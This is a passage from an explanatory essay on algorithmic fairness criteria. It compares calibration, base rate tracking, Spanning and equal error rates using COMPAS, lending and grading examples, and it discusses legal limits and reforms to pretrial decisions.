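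The example is convincing for yes-or-no verdicts, but less so for scores meant as probabilities. Of the 260 applicants judged qualified, 180 (69%) actually are. If the committee reported a 69% chance for each of them, it would understate the chance for the men and greatly overstate it for the women. One can call this inaccurate without calling it unfair, but a qualified man who lost the job because an employer relied on that number would have a better complaint than one who only learned that the verdicts were uncalibrated.

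In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) take fairness to mean the absence of wrongful discrimination, and argue that failing to calibrate scores between groups is discriminatory in some cases but not in others. In one of their cases, an uncalibrated recommendation system discriminates against a group because the scores serve its members less well. If they are right, fairness does not always require calibration, though it may for some uses of a score.

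### Base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a weaker requirement in 2022. In an example that Hu discusses, a tool gives drivers with good credit a risk score of 5% and drivers with bad credit a score of 10%. The actual risk is 3.75% for all young drivers, 2.5% for old drivers with good credit, and 5% for old drivers with bad credit. Relative to young drivers, the tool scores old drivers too harshly if they have good credit and too leniently if they have bad credit. If the four groups are equally large, these errors cancel out, and Eva considers the tool fair to both age groups although it is uncalibrated. Hu doubts this because the tool assigns some young drivers twice the risk of others, even though credit does not predict their actual risk.

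Eva's requirement, base rate tracking, says that the average score minus the base rate must be the same in each group. The idea is that a tool should treat groups differently only to the extent that they differ. In the driving example, both age groups have an average score of 7.5% and a base rate of 3.75%, so the scores meet the requirement.

Every calibrated score satisfies base rate tracking, because calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that a score can satisfy base rate tracking without being calibrated. Suppose two of three people in one group are positive and all three score 5/6, while one of three people in another group is positive and all three score 1/2. Both average scores are 1/6 above the base rate, so the difference between them equals the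 difference between the base rates, but neither group's scores are calibrated.

They then prove that this weaker requirement still conflicts with equal error rates, by which they mean balance for both classes. As before, let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its negatives and y the average score of its positives. The group's average score is (1 − p)x + py, so its average score minus its base rate is

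(1 − p)x + py − p = x − p(x + 1 − y).

Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the right-hand side can be the same in both groups only if x + 1 − y is zero. Since x is at least 0 and y is at most 1, x must be 0 and y must be 1, which is perfect prediction.

Stewart and colleagues state that the conflict remains if the requirement is that the average score divided by the base rate be the same in each group. They omit the proof, and their statement needs an exception for scores that are 0 for every negative, as with the classifier described earlier that has no false positives. It correctly labels 25 of 50 positives in one group of 100 people and 15 of 30 in another. If the labels count as scores of 0 and 1, the average score is half the base rate in both groups, and balance holds too, although the classifier misses half the positives. The conflict returns if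 any negatives have scores above 0.

Base rate tracking can also give opposite results for the same tool, depending on how its labels are converted to numbers. If COMPAS's low and high labels count as 0 and 1, the average is 59% for Black defendants and 35% for white defendants in ProPublica's data. This 24-point gap is twice the 12-point gap in base rates, so the tool seems to exaggerate the difference between the groups. If low instead counts as 31.8% and high as 61.9%, the overall rates of new arrests among people with those labels, the averages are 49.5% and 42.3%. The gap is then 7 points, so the tool seems to understate the difference.

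### Spanning

Nielsen and Stewart found a weaker version of calibration, which they call Spanning, that is compatible with equal error rates. It requires that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. If a group's base rate is 25% and everyone in it has a score above 25%, the tool overestimates the group, and Spanning rules this out.

In their simplest example, one of the three people in group 1 and two of the three in group 2 are positive. Every positive has a score of 2/3 and every negative a score of 1/3. Balance holds because positives have the same average score in both groups, and so do negatives. Spanning holds because the base rates are 1/3 and 2/3, the lowest and highest scores. The scores are not calibrated, since everyone with a score of 2/3 is positive. The average scores don't match the base rates either. Group 1's average is 4/9, above its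 base rate, and group 2's is 5/9, below its base rate.

These scores separate positives from negatives perfectly, but Spanning does not require this. Any classifier that assigns each label to at least one person in every group satisfies Spanning if its labels are treated as scores of 0 and 1, because every base rate lies between 0 and 1. COMPAS's labels therefore already satisfy it, and would still do so after any adjustment that equalized the error rates.

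Spanning lacks most of what makes calibration attractive. A score of 0.7 need not mean a 70% chance, or the same chance in each group, and a group's average score can be far from its base rate. In the group with a base rate of 25%, a single score below 25% would satisfy Spanning no matter how high the other scores were.

Nielsen and Stewart accept that Spanning is weak and do not propose it as sufficient for fairness. They point out that, like calibration, it can hold for every possible group only if prediction is perfect. They count this in its favour, because the ideal behind the requirement is then a tool that makes no mistakes. Hu uses the same fact about calibration to show how little calibration for a few groups guarantees. The two views are compatible, since a requirement can be based on a good ideal and still guarantee little when a tool falls short of that ideal.

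They also consider the worry that a developer could easily satisfy Spanning by giving one person in each group a score of 0 and another a score of 1. They reply that fairness may also require equal error rates, and that nobody can guarantee both without knowing the outcomes in advance. This is true if the error rates must be exactly equal, but in large groups, a lottery that gave each person a score of 0 or 1 with equal probability would satisfy Spanning and come very close to equal error rates, even though the scores would be unrelated to the outcomes.

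## Whether fairness requires equal error rates, and what to specify

The coins in Hedden's example have their true chances written on them, but a court has to judge defendants on the available evidence, and some people have less evidence in their favour than others. In 2023 the philosopher David Gray Grant used this difference to argue for equal error rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, living in a poor neighbourhood predicts both reoffending and failure to repay loans, so a poor person who would not reoffend and would repay a loan has trouble showing it. Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness.

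Suppose a tool labels people low risk if they have a steady job and high risk otherwise. Groups A and B each contain 100 people who are truly low risk, but 80 of them have steady jobs in A and only 40 in B. There are also 30 truly high-risk people in A and 90 in B, none with a steady job. The tool therefore labels 50 people high risk in A and 150 in B. That label is correct for 60% of them in both groups, so predictive parity holds. But the tool mislabels 20% of the low-risk people in A and 60% of those in B.

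Grant concludes that procedural fairness requires a revised form of equalized odds, based on a person's real risk at the time of the decision rather than on whether a new arrest follows. Under this version, two people who are really low risk should have the same chance of being labeled high risk, whichever group they belong to. Hedden's predictor meets this requirement because it uses the true chance shown on each coin, which puts everyone on the correct side of the threshold. But no court can check the requirement directly, because records show who had a new arrest, not how likely each person was to have one.

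### Unequal errors as evidence

Others make the weaker claim that unequal errors are a reason to suspect unfairness. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that calibration concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which may show how a decision-maker weighs one error against the other. In ProPublica's counts, the ratio is 1.51 for Black defendants (805 false positives to 532 false negatives) and 0.76 for white defendants (349 to 461), which is consistent with treating false positives as less serious when the defendant is Black.

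Hellman does not treat a difference in this ratio as unfair in itself, because the ratio also depends on the base rate. If both of COMPAS's error rates were 35% for each group, the ratio would be 0.94 for Black defendants and 1.54 for white defendants. Equalizing the error rates would reverse the imbalance in Hellman's measure rather than remove it. Fleisher's *Fairness Criteria as Evidence* takes a similar view of all the statistical criteria. Each has counterexamples as a definition of fairness, but meeting or violating one can still be evidence about fairness.

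Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), think that predictions can be unjust however they are used. They object to a model that works less well for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one, if its makers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. The theorems do not rule out meeting this demand, since it requires only improvements that are possible. But applying it requires a measure of how well a model works, and the size of the gap between groups depends on the measure. COMPAS's labels were correct for 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants, a much smaller gap than the one in false positive rates. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that both track crime patterns and both distribute harm unevenly under unjust conditions. It argues that no prevailing theory, including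 predictive justice, can fully explain why they seem morally different.

### The problem of clear cases

The main statistical objection to error rates is called infra-marginality. When a judge applies one threshold to everyone, a small change in the rule affects only people near the threshold, at the margin. Error rates also depend on how many people are far from it. Manish Raghavan, one of the authors of the 2016 theorem, credits the objection to Corbett-Davies and Goel in a survey called *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*

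The Broward County figures show how much a false positive rate can depend on who is arrested. Suppose police had arrested another 1,637 Black residents, all of whom got low COMPAS scores and had no new arrest within two years. The 805 Black false positives would then be out of 3,432 defendants with no new arrest instead of 1,795, and the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to 23%, the same as for white defendants. The tool would not have changed, and no earlier defendant would be better off. It is hard to accept the false positive rate as a measure of fair treatment when police can lower it by arresting more low-risk people.

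Grant's version has the same weakness whenever the evidence is imperfect. In the steady-jobs example, adding 100 low-risk people with jobs to group B would cut its error rate from 60% to 30% without helping the 60 low-risk people who lack jobs. Those 60 may well have a complaint, but their group's error rate is a poor measure of it.

### The costs behind the threshold

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that fairness depends on the risks people bear and on how decision-makers weigh the harms of error. Suppose correct decisions do no harm, a false positive does harm *a* and a false negative does harm *b*. For a defendant with risk *p* of reoffending, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*a* from detention and *pb* from release, so the threshold for detention is *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). If needless detention is twice as bad as a missed reoffender, the threshold is 67%.

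Long allows thresholds to differ by group if the harm from errors differs. He says there are many reasons to believe that detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities. If needlessly detaining a Black defendant were three times as bad as releasing one who reoffends, the threshold for detaining Black defendants would be a 75% risk of reoffending. Equalizing false positive rates also requires different thresholds, but it sets them according to base rates, regardless of how much harm the errors do.

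Long's main example is a teacher grading two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2. In each section, 80% of the Bs are deserved, so 2 of the 20 A papers in section 1 get a B (10%), as do 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40%). Filbert, one of those four students, can complain about his grade, but Long argues that he cannot complain of unfairness to his section, because he has no reason to wish he had been in the other one, where a B was just as likely to be a mistake.

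That is true if Filbert's paper would have got the same grade in either section. But a teacher who ignores which section a paper comes from will misjudge A papers four times as often in section 2 only if a larger share of the A papers there look like B papers. If they do because of disadvantage, Grant's complaint applies again. But if the teacher marked section 2 more harshly because fewer of its students deserve an A, Filbert might have got his A in section 1, and he has good reason to prefer that section. The example therefore shows that unequal error rates need not be unfair, but whether they are depends on why the errors differ.

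Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. For example, needless detentions may do more harm when they are concentrated in one community, which would justify a higher threshold for detention there.

### Comparing matched people

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to keep both predictive parity and equal error rates by testing them only on matched people. Members of one group are matched with members of the other who are similar in every respect except group membership.

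Suppose 10% of high earners and 40% of low earners default on their loans, whatever their race. Of 100 white applicants, 80 are high earners, so the base rate is 16%. Of 100 Black applicants, 20 are high earners, so the base rate is 34%. Matching by income leaves 20 high earners and 20 low earners of each race, with a base rate of 25% in both groups. The theorems allow calibration and equal error rates to hold together when base rates are equal, and here any score based only on income meets both.

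The test leaves out 60 low-earning Black applicants who have no white match, and a critic of the lender may care most about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a deeper objection with the work of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. If being steered towards mathematics is part of what it is to be male in our society, then a man and a woman who both studied mathematics differ in more than sex. Income may likewise be part of what constitutes race, in which case matching by income would remove some of what the test is meant to examine. Matching can still show whether a tool treats similar applicants differently, but someone has to decide and defend which traits make them similar.

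### Writing the requirement down

None of these arguments shows that fairness always requires equal error rates, but a court or company may still have reason to require them. It then has to specify which outcome to record, which groups to compare, which error to count and how large a gap to tolerate. A requirement might read: "Among defendants who would have no new violent arrest within two years if released, the share detained may differ by at most 5 percentage points between Black and white defendants." This requirement applies to the decision to detain, not to the score.

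Using arrests as the outcome brings in any bias in policing. The example also requires a number that nobody can observe, because a detained defendant has no chance to be arrested again in the community. It would need to include a method for estimating that number.

Which error matters more depends on what the label leads to. If high-risk defendants go to jail, a false positive does grave harm. If they are offered services, a false positive gives someone help they did not need, and missing someone who needed it is the more serious error. In that case white defendants would have the stronger complaint, since COMPAS misses them more often. Long imagines a cash payment for everyone at high risk of a new arrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black defendants, denying some of them money that white defendants with the same risk would get.

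### Separate requirements for the score and the decision

A specification can also apply the two conditions to different outputs, as Reich and Vijaykumar do, by requiring a calibrated score and equal error rates in the decision. This does not contradict the theorems, which concern cases where a single output, either a score or a label, must meet both conditions.

Take the earlier case of a classifier with error rates of 35% in both groups at Broward County's base rates. The share of people with a new arrest would be:

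| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Classed as high risk | 66% | 55% |
| Classed as low risk | 36% | 26% |

If each person's score is the percentage in their cell, the scores are calibrated within groups. Reich and Vijaykumar put ProPublica's cutoff at a probability of 54%, which implies that a false positive is 1.17 times as bad as a false negative. A judge who detained everyone at or above 54% would detain exactly the people classed as high risk, so the error rates would be equal.

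At a threshold of 60%, however, the judge would detain the high-risk Black defendants and no white defendants, so the false positive rate would be 35% for Black defendants and zero for white defendants. Raghavan's survey notes that the method requires a human decision-maker who only applies the threshold, which may not be acceptable in practice.

Reich and Vijaykumar also tested their method on lending, using survey data on who could pay their rent, mortgage and bills. The most accurate model approved 80% of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66% of those with less. Their method approved 73% of creditworthy applicants in each group and raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532 on their scale. A common alternative, withholding sensitive data from the model, approved only 60% of the more educated group and 52% of the less educated, and raised the loss to 0.591.

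### What happens when developers adjust a model

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a common tool that adjusts a finished model by choosing a threshold for each group. Narla ran eight evaluations on seven independent data sources, covering criminal justice, income, law school, consumer and agricultural lending, health care and education, and reported results for 21 combinations of model and evaluation. Requiring equal error rates shrank the largest gap between groups in 15 of the 21 combinations and widened it in the other six.

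The main results are for statistical parity, where the effect of adjustment depended on the size of the original gap. Adjustment reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations where it had been above 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5 points. Those four come from only two lending datasets, so they are weak evidence that adjusting a nearly equal model usually increases the gap, but they are a good reason to measure the gap before trying to fix it.

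Some of the failures came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and these groups could determine the largest gap on their own. Without them, one model's original gap in error rates fell from 100 points to about 30. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people, statistical parity improved in 13 of the 14 combinations with large gaps. The remaining combination improved when the thresholds came from data the model had not trained on. A requirement should therefore state a minimum group size and call for testing on new data.

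A model can also have a small gap between groups and still produce bad results. One lending model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Adjustment brought the ratio close to 1, but the model had predicted default for less than 4% of borrowers and now predicted it for about 40% in every quarter. Only 20% actually defaulted. Part of the increase may come from the tool's different accuracy target, as Narla acknowledges. A requirement that limits only the gap would still permit this outcome, so the requirement should also limit the error rates themselves.

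### Why a longer checklist does not certify fairness

*The Pokémon Theorem* proves that no finite list of measures can close all such loopholes. If the data for two groups differ in any way, an algorithm can satisfy every criterion on the list and there will still be another that it violates, even if the base rates are equal.

Each criterion compares the groups in only one respect. Suppose half of group A are young people with prior arrests and the other half are older people without them. In group B, half are young people without prior arrests and the other half are older people with them. Half of each group is young and half has prior arrests, so checking either trait alone finds no difference. But a tool that flags young people with prior arrests flags half of group A and nobody in group B. One can add a check for this combination, but richer data always contain further differences.

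Adding well-chosen criteria reduces the largest possible remaining difference, though never to zero. Allowing a tolerance also has a drawback that grows with the number of criteria. If *m* independent criteria are each met to within ε, another violation is certain when the overall difference between the groups is more than √*m* × ε.

The theorem shows that some other criterion fails, but not that the failure matters morally. Some criterion would fail even for groups that differed only in their favourite colours. The theorem is therefore a reason not to call a tool "certified fair", but no reason to stop checking for the differences that matter. *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, by Defrance and De Bie, identifies the largest sets of common fairness definitions that a classifier can satisfy together.

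### What American law requires

The law leaves most of these choices open. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds including race and sex, but does not specify a statistical measure. Narla notes that the Act does not adopt the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline for employment. Under that rule, a selection rate for one group below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact.

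COMPAS would fail such a test, since it classes 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants as low risk, a ratio of 63%. But the test compares only selection rates, so it cannot settle a dispute about calibration and error rates. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, add that the test is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination even in employment, and that it flags some harmless practices and misses some that deserve scrutiny.

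The law may also restrict the remedy. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, says that an explicitly higher threshold for Black defendants would often be illegal because it treats people differently by race. Hellman thinks designers wrongly assume that the law forbids any use of race, and that this keeps them from making algorithms as fair and accurate as they could be.

### Changing the decision instead of the score

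Green mainly argues that a better score is often the wrong goal. With Broward County's base rates, even a perfect predictor would classify 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants as high risk. Green argues that if that label leads to jail, the court punishes Black communities for the unjust conditions that raised their risk.

Green proposes two kinds of reform. One is to reduce the differences in risk, for example through education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which reduce crime. The other is to make a high-risk label less harmful. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without an increase in reoffending, and some programmes offer high-risk defendants support instead of jail. Green also cites research finding that detention prevents some crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend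 later, with no net effect on crime.

Green calls this an escape from the impossibility of fairness. The first reform is an escape if it makes base rates equal. The second leaves the conflict in place, as Raghavan acknowledges in his survey. But errors do less harm when the worst result is an unneeded offer of help, and a court that detains fewer people has fewer chances to detain someone needlessly.
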